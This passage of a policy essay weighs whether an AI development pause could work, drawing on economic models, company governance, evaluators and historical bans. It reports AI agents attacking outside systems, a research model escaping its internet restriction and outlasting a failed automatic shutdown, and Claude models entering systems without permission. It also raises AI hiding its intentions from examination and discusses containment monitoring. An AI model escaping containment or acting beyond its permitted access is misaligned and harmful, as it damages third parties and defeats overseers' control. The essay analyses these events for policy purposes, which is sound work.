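The desire to build frontier AI might also weaken during a pause. Interest in AI has fallen before. After a critical report by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973, the British government cut most of its support for AI research. In the late 1980s, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed, and many of the companies that made them failed. No government had ordered a pause in either case, but both show that funders and people working on AI leave the field when they stop expecting results.

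Offshore drilling is a closer parallel, because a government temporarily stopped a profitable activity. After the Deepwater Horizon disaster in 2010, the US government halted deepwater exploration in the Gulf of Mexico for about five months and wrote stricter safety rules. A few rigs left for other countries. The companies resumed drilling, but oil production in the US part of the Gulf fell and did not set a new annual record until 2016. The halt was only one cause, since older fields were also declining and permits took longer to get. Still, the companies evidently did not make up for the lost time as soon as the halt ended.

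A long AI pause could have a similar effect. A two-year pause would use up about 40% of the five-year working life of the companies' chips. Investors who expected rapid growth might refuse to pay for replacements. If companies then needed an extra year to rebuild, the total delay would be three years and the risk in the example would fall to 8.4%. One of OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted less than two weeks and the other about two weeks, too short to have this effect.

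However, AI companies also pay for much of the world's safety research. If their income stopped growing, they might cut that research too, and each year of delay would then reduce risk by less. A government that imposed a long pause would be wise to fund some of the research itself.

### Whether a temporary rule can have lasting effects

A pause would be most valuable if companies came out of it wanting to build safer AI. Economists have studied how a temporary policy can do this for clean energy. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, model an economy in which researchers choose between improving a clean technology and improving a dirty one:

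1. Researchers go where they expect the most profit.
2. If the two technologies are close substitutes, the more advanced one has the larger market, so improving it pays better.
3. The dirty technology starts ahead, so it attracts the research and moves further ahead.
4. A carbon tax and a subsidy for clean research can reverse this, and the clean technology begins to catch up.
5. Once the clean technology is far enough ahead, research on it pays better without help, and the government can end the policy.

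The researchers want profit throughout, but the policy changes which research is profitable.

The result depends on how easily buyers can switch between dirty and clean energy, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 3, a 1% rise in the relative price of dirty energy reduces its use relative to clean energy by about 3%. At that elasticity, if the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one, research on it is about 2.5 times as profitable, other things being equal. If the clean technology improved by 5% a year while the dirty one did not improve, it would close that gap in about 14 years.

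Under the paper's standard assumptions, a temporary policy can prevent an environmental disaster only if the elasticity is above 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, a temporary policy can still shift research to clean technology permanently, but the growing economy keeps using more dirty energy, so preventing a disaster requires a permanent policy.

Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) tested part of this theory in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, using car-industry patents from several thousand companies and inventors. Because companies sell in different countries, a rise in one country's fuel taxes affects some of them more than others. When the fuel price a company faced was 10% higher, it filed about 10% more patents for clean technology, such as electric and hybrid cars, and about 6% fewer for petrol and diesel engines. Companies also tended to keep developing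 the kind of technology they had developed before. In a simulation where fuel prices rose 40% from their 2005 level, clean technology overtook dirty technology after about 15 years.

The car patents are good evidence that profit-seeking companies change what they invent when the rewards change. They are weaker evidence about temporary rules, because the study did not test what happens after a price falls again. The 15 years in the simulation is also much longer than most proposed pauses.

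For AI, the equivalent of clean technology would be models that people can inspect and control. Many customers would probably accept these as close substitutes for ordinary models if they did the same work at the same price. If controllable models were always less capable, far fewer customers would switch, and the old methods would return when the rule ended. Officials would also need a way to measure controllability, which is much harder than measuring exhaust emissions.

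A pause would have the effect in the model only if it made safer methods more profitable, perhaps by paying for research on them or by letting companies that use them resume first. Merely stopping all training would not redirect development.

### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who later co-founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, worries that a pause could last far too long. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would impose open-ended restrictions that held back advanced AI for more than ten years. A government could write such a ban into law, keep extending a temporary pause, or set standards so strict that nobody could meet them.

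Barnett's example of an extended pause is German nuclear power. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the German government ordered the country's oldest reactors shut down for three months, and they never restarted. Parliament voted that summer to close all the others by 2022, and the last three closed in April 2023. The owners, profit-seeking companies that wanted to keep their reactors running, eventually won about €2.4 billion in compensation, but the closures went ahead.

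Germany already had a large anti-nuclear movement and a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power, which the government had weakened only months before Fukushima. This makes the example less surprising. A temporary pause is much more likely to become permanent where many voters already want a ban.

Barnett gives two reasons to expect the same with AI. First, an AI might hide its intentions even from close examination, so companies might need decades to prove that a model is safe, if they could do it at all. Second, chips and methods would build up during a pause, so the longer it lasted, the larger the jump in capabilities would be when it ended, and the more afraid governments would be to end it.

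Barnett thinks a very long pause would deprive people of the wealth and medical advances that AI might bring, and that enforcing it would become steadily more intrusive. The price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. At that rate, even if a ban made chips ten times as expensive, they would return to their old price in seven to ten years. Better methods would reduce the cost of training further, until governments had to monitor many people instead of a few companies. He fears that only something like a global police state could then enforce the ban.

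A law could reduce the danger by requiring a new vote to renew the pause and stating in advance which tests would end it. Barnett's objection applies much more strongly to the open-ended prohibition proposed in 2025 than to the six-month pause proposed in 2023.

Barnett's worry is hard to reconcile with the futility argument. If commercial pressure always restarted profitable work, Germany's reactors would have reopened. But his point about falling costs suggests that both could be partly right. A ban could outlast the companies that first opposed it, then fail many years later when almost anyone could afford to train dangerous AI.

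## Can AI companies restrain themselves without being forced?

AI companies could also slow down without a law requiring it. OpenAI and Anthropic are the best test of whether they would, because both wrote limits on the pursuit of profit into their legal structures before they made any profit.

### OpenAI's cap on profit

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. Donations could not pay for the computing power it wanted, so in 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money while the non-profit stayed in control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. If a $10 million stake grew to $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the non-profit would get $2 billion.

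A cap that high reduces investors' returns only if the company becomes enormously valuable, which began to look likely after ChatGPT's release in 2022. The Economist reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, reaching six times its original level after a decade. In October 2025 OpenAI dropped the cap, so the investor in the example would now keep the full $3 billion. The business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also consider a stated public purpose. The non-profit received about 26% of the shares and kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.

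The non-profit kept that power partly because OpenAI was not free to give it up. In 2024 OpenAI planned to end the non-profit's control, but it dropped the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities. They later let the restructuring go ahead without the cap.

The non-profit's control was also weaker in practice than on paper. In November 2023 its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. The board had complained about Altman's candour and was not trying to stop any AI training, but a board that tried to stop training could face the same threat.

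### Anthropic's trust and its promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. The law therefore allows them to give up profit for safety, but it rarely obliges them to, and only shareholders can sue if they get the balance wrong.

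Anthropic added a second safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of the directors, so in principle they could appoint a board that would slow AI development against investors' wishes. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures did not keep up. It dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told Time magazine that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones.

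Kaplan's reason is the same as in the two-firm example, where a firm that is Careful alone earns 2 while its Fast rival earns 16. This helps explain why the promise was expensive to keep, but it is weaker evidence that keeping it would have been useless. In Gan's model of three racing companies, a company that slows down alone still achieves about a quarter of the benefit of a rule common to all three.

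Seven months later Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of around $2 trillion. Its leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). A company that goes public must disclose its accounts and risks, which helps outsiders check it, but it also takes on shareholders who paid a price that assumes rapid growth. Altman said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

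### The race to the top

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that competition can also spread caution, a process he calls a "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

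The mechanism is compatible with profit-seeking. In the two-firm example, a reputation for care worth more than $6 billion would have the same effect as the fine. The reward shrinks once every company has adopted the practice, because the practice no longer distinguishes any of them, but a company that then abandoned it would stand out.

Voluntary restraint works only for practices that other people can see. Anthropic had a chatbot ready in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly for fear of starting a race. Few people knew, no rival did the same, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, and its decision gained the world a few months at most.

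A more public test came in February 2026, when the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop its bans on using its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, although it risked losing a contract worth up to $200 million, and the department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Within days, OpenAI signed its own agreement with the department, then added stronger wording against surveillance after a public outcry. The work went to a rival, as critics of unilateral restraint would expect, but OpenAI also moved partway towards Anthropic's terms.

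Amodei acknowledges that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but he is not a neutral judge, and nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic.

### Amodei's three-step plan

By September 2026 Amodei had decided that safety research alone was not enough. Amodei gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) had attacked outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. One target was Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of this kind could take over the entire internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars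 in damage. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives a team of outsiders lasting access, much like an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law would otherwise forbid it.
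3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made the same commitment within days. This is the best example so far of the Race to the Top, although OpenAI was under heavy pressure after its agents' attacks and might have accepted evaluators anyway. In November, Amodei also outlined legislation that would apply his principles to every frontier company.

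The other two steps are the ones that would slow development, and they depend on other people. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", but he still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed a possible pause over a single weekend, and share prices dipped around the world the following Monday, according to Olson's *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (2026). But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company already has the responsibility and incentive to train its models safely. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips, said that market forces made new laws unnecessary. The support of OpenAI's Sam Altman for the plan of Anthropic's Dario Amodei also helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit,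 according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so companies that want to slow down together may need a government's permission.

### Whether evaluators can check the company that admits them

Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that evaluators cannot check a company that pays them and gives them access. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is probably genuine, but thinks Amodei puts his commercial ambitions first.

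Karpf argues that pay would give evaluators embedded in AI companies a conflict of interest. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If an embedded evaluator earns a fifth of that, or $80,000, Karpf expects the evaluator to eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the evaluator earns the full $400,000, he thinks the money will probably come from people who have invested in the company. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that banks admit supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He sees a closer parallel in Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

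Amodei names METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as the evaluator. Karpf quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Olson reports that Anthropic's competitors also distrust METR because of its financial and personal ties to the company.

Karpf's worry about pay is supported by good experimental evidence. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people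 repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported far more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution.

Auditors in the same industry therefore gave much better results under different rules. A common fund could pay AI evaluators too, and someone other than the company being evaluated could assign them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body. The industry would probably have to fund it, but evaluators would at least not depend on any one company. Elon Musk would have competitors test one another's models. They would certainly want to find faults, but they might also exaggerate them.

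Even evaluators with no power to stop a company can be useful if they can publish what they find. METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and Amodei used its findings to argue that the whole industry should slow down. But a company that can end an evaluator's access can still avoid the worst embarrassment.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of checks that frontier developers should have:

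- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it can help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

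The Accord is not legally binding and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn its measures into law. Amodei called it only "a start", whereas David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

The Accord also contained little that was new. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies had already adopted several of its practices. The board committee and the outside auditor could still make a difference at companies that lacked them. But the Accord sets no limit on speed or capability, so a signatory can comply fully and keep racing. That probably helps explain why Zuckerberg and Huang were willing to sign two weeks after rejecting a coordinated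 slowdown.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. It announced the first pause on 18 August, after the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks it stopped some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It also tightened security and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes the company as shifting resources towards safety.

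The new security was not good enough. On 20 September a research model got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, TechSpot reports. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, links the second pause to the failure of the upgrades made after the first incident.

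The second pause lasted until 1 October and went further. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them, and running them with tools. It said it would resume only after testing its fixes. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the escaped model and planned a new run.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed a product, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but OpenAI's head of safety systems said it "didn't quite meet the bar" because of the risk of unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later.

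The company changed several practices as a result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes training frontier models without live internet access and using the company's strongest models to look for weaknesses in their own containment. A central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also wants developers to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats that standard as a goal.

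These changes are evidence against the premise that nothing done during a pause makes the resumed work safer. A halt that takes 35 seconds instead of two and a half hours is an improvement, if it works when needed.

The pauses are weaker evidence that a company will hold back before something goes wrong, because both followed security failures. By September, OpenAI also faced a Senate investigation. According to Basu, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' systems.

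A short training pause may also have been a smaller sacrifice for OpenAI than it seems, because it could free chips to serve paying customers. In early September the company was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, as Siddiqui notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026).

### A limit on capability

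On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a more ambitious proposal that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

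Such limits need a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in three places, the product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is one divided by that, or 4. A perfect predictor would score 1, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity. Perplexity takes little computation to measure and usually improves smoothly as models grow, so inspectors could see when models were approaching the limit.

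Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Older research supports the first point. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of that time predicted text better than people, although people were far better at most kinds of work.

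Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI had partly paused this kind of training in August. A badly chosen limit could therefore move development towards the methods that worry researchers most.

Neither company has offered to stay below such a limit if the other does not. But these two fierce competitors are arguing about how to measure a limit, not whether to have one. This is significant because inspectors could not enforce a limit without a way to measure it.

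### The charge that Anthropic is not safe

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. Supporters include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

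Amodei's November essay contains Anthropic's main defence against this kind of criticism. He argues that several groups can build powerful AI, so the risk depends on how they build it. He says Anthropic makes the whole industry safer by developing methods and practices that others adopt. He also writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

The refusal to accept the Defense Department's terms supports his claim about revenue. The larger claim, that the world is safer with Anthropic in the race, is harder to defend. *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and colleagues, models the effect of adding a team to a race. If no team knows anyone's capability, and μ and enmity both equal 1, adding a third team to a race between two raises the probability of disaster from 50% to 67%. The newcomer would have to reduce enmity among all the teams by a third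 to bring the risk back to 50%. Anthropic may have improved its rivals' practices by that much, but its relations with OpenAI do not suggest that enmity has fallen.

A company can be more careful and more open than its competitors, as Anthropic may well be, and still not be safe, because it can still take risks that society would not accept. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has itself disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission.

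### How much the companies have given up

OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, and the first covered only some of its training. In early December, the best Chinese open-weight model was 93 days behind the leading proprietary models. Even if both pauses had stopped all progress at OpenAI, they would have used up little more than a quarter of a lead that size. A six-month pause, like the one proposed in 2023, would have lasted about twice as long as that lead, and OpenAI's American rivals are probably less than 93 days behind.

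No leading AI company has shown that it would voluntarily fall far behind its competitors in building better models. Anthropic's promise to pause might have required this, but the company withdrew the promise before it had to choose whether to keep it. Companies have accepted evaluators, audits, short delays and even the loss of a large customer, but none of these put them far behind.

Anthropic's decision to drop its promise strongly supports critics who doubt that voluntary restraint will be enough. But a rule that bound every competitor might still work, because it would remove the reason Anthropic gave for that decision.

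## Have bans held against products that made money?

Even a rule that bound every AI company would have to stay in force despite the profits lost because of it. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who later co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, argued that if a technology is workable and could make a lot of money, stopping people from developing it is "probably impossible". *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the whole passage, which shows that Bostrom's claim is narrower than it sounds.

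Bostrom's reason was that the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance, so a ban with no breaches would be extremely difficult, at least for technologies that need no rare materials or large factories. He accepted that an imperfectly enforced ban might be enough for some technologies, such as ozone-destroying chemicals. For others, such as tiny robots that copy themselves in the wild, a single breach could be fatal. Frontier AI does not fit his main argument at present, because training it takes huge data centres and scarce chips. But if one uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe, an imperfectly enforced ban might not be enough.

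Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses imperfect bans too quickly, since a lock is worth having even if it won't stop a determined burglar. He also argues that a technology's commercial potential can change. Public opposition made some kinds of nuclear technology so expensive that nobody developed them. A fair test of Bostrom's claim has to use what companies expected to earn before a ban. Otherwise a defender of Bostrom could reply that those nuclear technologies had no large commercial potential, and no ban could ever count against the claim, because every successful ban makes its target unprofitable.

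### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and filled the bubbles in plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these gases would rise into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, an American company, was the largest producer, with about a quarter of the world market. By the late 1980s it was selling about $600 million of CFCs a year, roughly 2% of its revenue.

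DuPont promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they endangered health, but in the meantime it lobbied against restrictions. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Around 1981, when further rules looked unlikely, DuPont largely gave up its research on substitutes. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year DuPont publicly supported international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

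In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. DuPont still opposed a complete phase-out. When three US senators reminded it of its promise, it replied on 4 March 1988 that the evidence did not justify stopping. Eleven days later a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and on 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments later moved the rich countries' deadline for a full phase-out to 1996 and gave developing countries until 2010.

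The evidence clearly influenced DuPont, but so did its commercial interests. CFCs were a cheap commodity that many companies could make, while the substitutes would sell for much more and few rivals had the expertise to produce them. DuPont also feared that the United States would restrict CFCs alone, leaving European producers free to keep making them. Once regulation seemed likely, an international rule suited DuPont better than an American one.

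The treaty also made it costly for a country to stay outside. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990, and within a few years they also stopped exporting CFCs to them and buying their CFC refrigerators and air conditioners. Countries outside the treaty could then trade these goods only with each other, and their number shrank as more countries joined. Members also set up a fund to pay developing countries' conversion costs. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, plus another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the treaty.

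Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, concludes that the treaty and the rules that followed it triggered almost all of the research on CFC substitutes, which made it cheaper, and so easier, to tighten the limits later. Dugoua compared research on the substitutes with research on molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% relative to the comparison group, and scientific articles by 500%. These results count against the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because substitutes were already available.

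This is what the theory of redirected innovation predicts, and it happened while every company involved was still seeking profit. DuPont had identified possible replacements for CFCs in the 1970s, and its five-year estimate shows that it knew roughly what work remained. But in 1987 cheap production, safety tests and redesigned refrigerators did not exist yet, and companies had little reason to pay for them until governments acted.

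Countries have now phased out about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances that the treaty controls. In 2022, the treaty's scientific advisers expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. But in 2018, scientists who sample the air had reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell back quickly. The breach delayed the recovery only slightly, so Bostrom was right that a ban can work for ozone even if some people break it.

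Many of the main replacements are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments extended the treaty to phase those down too. Schmachtenberger's theory predicts new dangers of this kind, but here governments were able to use the same treaty to deal with both dangers.

### Leaded petrol

The record on leaded petrol is much less encouraging. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company called Ethyl to sell it. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and in October 1924 five workers at a Standard Oil plant died after exposure to the additive.

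In May 1925 Ethyl suspended sales while a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General investigated. The committee had about seven months, examined some 250 drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that longer exposure might still prove harmful and asked for more research. Sales resumed in 1926, the government did not fund the research, and for about forty years most studies came from scientists the industry paid, much as tobacco companies later paid for research on smoking. Critics of an AI pause predict the same outcome, in which the pressure returns, companies make up the lost ground, and hardly anyone uses the time well.

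Regulators finally restricted leaded petrol once another powerful industry needed lead-free fuel. The Clean Air Act of 1970 forced carmakers to cut exhaust pollution sharply. Lead ruins the catalytic converters they chose to fit, so General Motors now wanted petrol without the additive it had helped to create. From 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol. It also ordered refineries to reduce the lead in the rest. Ethyl sued, and lost in 1976 by one judge's vote.

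Some refineries could remove lead much more cheaply than others, so from 1982 the EPA let a refinery that used less lead than the limit allowed sell the difference to one that used more. Suppose removing a gram costs refinery A one cent and refinery B four cents. If A removes an extra 10 million grams and sells the rights to B at two cents each, A gains $100,000, B saves $200,000, and the total amount of lead stays the same. The EPA reduced the limit from 1.1 grams per gallon of leaded petrol in 1982 to 0.1 in 1986, then ended the trading after 1987.

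The average American's blood contained 78% less lead around 1990 than in the late 1970s, mainly because refineries removed lead from petrol. The EPA estimated that its final cut to the amount of lead allowed in petrol would cost refineries about $600 million a year and bring benefits several times larger. Refineries that had already invested in making unleaded petrol had reason to oppose weaker limits, which would have helped competitors that hadn't invested. In 1981 the Reagan administration considered relaxing the rules, but the following year it tightened them.

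The additive stayed on sale abroad for decades. Innospec, its last major manufacturer, admitted in 2010 to bribing officials in Indonesia and Iraq to keep buying it. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, 47 years after unleaded petrol became widely available in the United States. The United Nations Environment Programme estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

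The ban therefore succeeded against a profitable product, but only after the product had harmed several generations. If frontier AI could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a ban that came fifty years late would be useless.

### Supersonic flight over land

In the 1960s the US government paid Boeing to develop a supersonic airliner, and airlines took out options on 74 Concordes, the rival aircraft from Britain and France. The Federal Aviation Administration tested public reaction in 1964 by producing 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City. Most residents said they could learn to live with them, but complaints of damage helped end the tests early. Congress stopped funding Boeing's aircraft in 1971.

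Two years later the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States without special permission. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom, and that the technology for monitoring and controlling booms was too limited. The agency therefore banned supersonic flight to prevent the noise, while noting that aircraft might one day fly that fast without a boom reaching the ground.

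Only the state airlines of Britain and France bought Concordes, and the manufacturers built just 20. The American ban closed off some of the most valuable routes, but Concorde also burned a lot of fuel, and even before the ban, airlines had doubted that Boeing's design would make money. The ban lasted more than fifty years, but it faced little commercial pressure.

That pressure has increased, and the government is reversing the ban. President Trump ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal it by early December, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The agency missed the deadline and published its proposal in July 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would also force a repeal, and a Senate committee has approved a similar one. The ban was still in force when the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the rules on 25 August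 2026. The FAA's *Supersonic Flight* sets a mid-2027 target for the final version.

The proposal would replace the speed limit with a noise limit of 0.11 pounds per square foot of pressure at the ground, compared with about 2 for Concorde. Pilots could meet it by flying at speeds and heights where the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upwards. Boom, a company developing an airliner for 60 to 80 passengers, expects to fly this way and claims there is a market for more than 1,000 supersonic aircraft. If the new limit works, people on the ground will keep most of the protection the speed limit gave them.

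International rivalry affected the timing. Greenberg Traurig notes that the United Nations aviation body does not expect to finish a global standard until about 2031, and that the FAA decided not to wait.

A cap on the computing power used to train AI would resemble the 1973 ban, because it would restrict something officials can measure as a proxy for a danger they cannot. The FAA's experience suggests that such a rule can outlast its original justification. The ban also gave manufacturers little reason to develop quieter aircraft, since even a quiet one would not have been allowed to carry passengers over land at supersonic speed.

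### Heritable editing of human embryos

Heritable editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that the resulting child can pass on. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and her colleagues reviewed the policies of 106 countries in 2020. Of these, 75 prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions, and none expressly allowed it. In the United States, Congress has since 2015 attached a clause to the annual budget that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering an application. The clause must be renewed every year, so it is legally a short pause that Congress has kept extending.

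In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos his team had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines already forbade the procedure but carried no specific criminal penalty. A court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and China later made implanting an edited embryo a crime. By the end of 2025, nobody had publicly reported another such birth.

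The ban therefore failed once, then held for at least six years. There was little commercial pressure to break it during that time, partly because most couples at risk of passing on a serious inherited disease can instead have several embryos tested and choose one without it. Editing would be far more profitable if it could make healthy children taller, cleverer or longer-lived, but nobody knows how to do that safely.

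Investors have become interested. In October 2025 the company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing. Its backers include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at working in countries that allow the procedure, such as the United Arab Emirates. The company says it will not try to start a pregnancy unless its research shows that editing is safe. Another company, Manhattan Genomics, started work the same year. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies for gene therapy had called for a ten-year international moratorium.

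This is the best current example of growing commercial pressure to get round a ban. It is too early to say whether the bans will hold. The sums are also tiny compared with investment in AI, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

### Comparing the four bans with AI

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Supersonic flight | Embryo editing | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Substitute** | New chemicals, mostly developed after the treaty | Unleaded petrol, at a slightly higher cost | Ordinary jets | Embryo testing, for most inherited diseases | Existing or narrower models, for some uses |
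| **Producers** | A few large chemical companies | A few additive makers, many refineries | Two or three aircraft projects | Potentially many fertility laboratories | A few companies, mostly in two countries |
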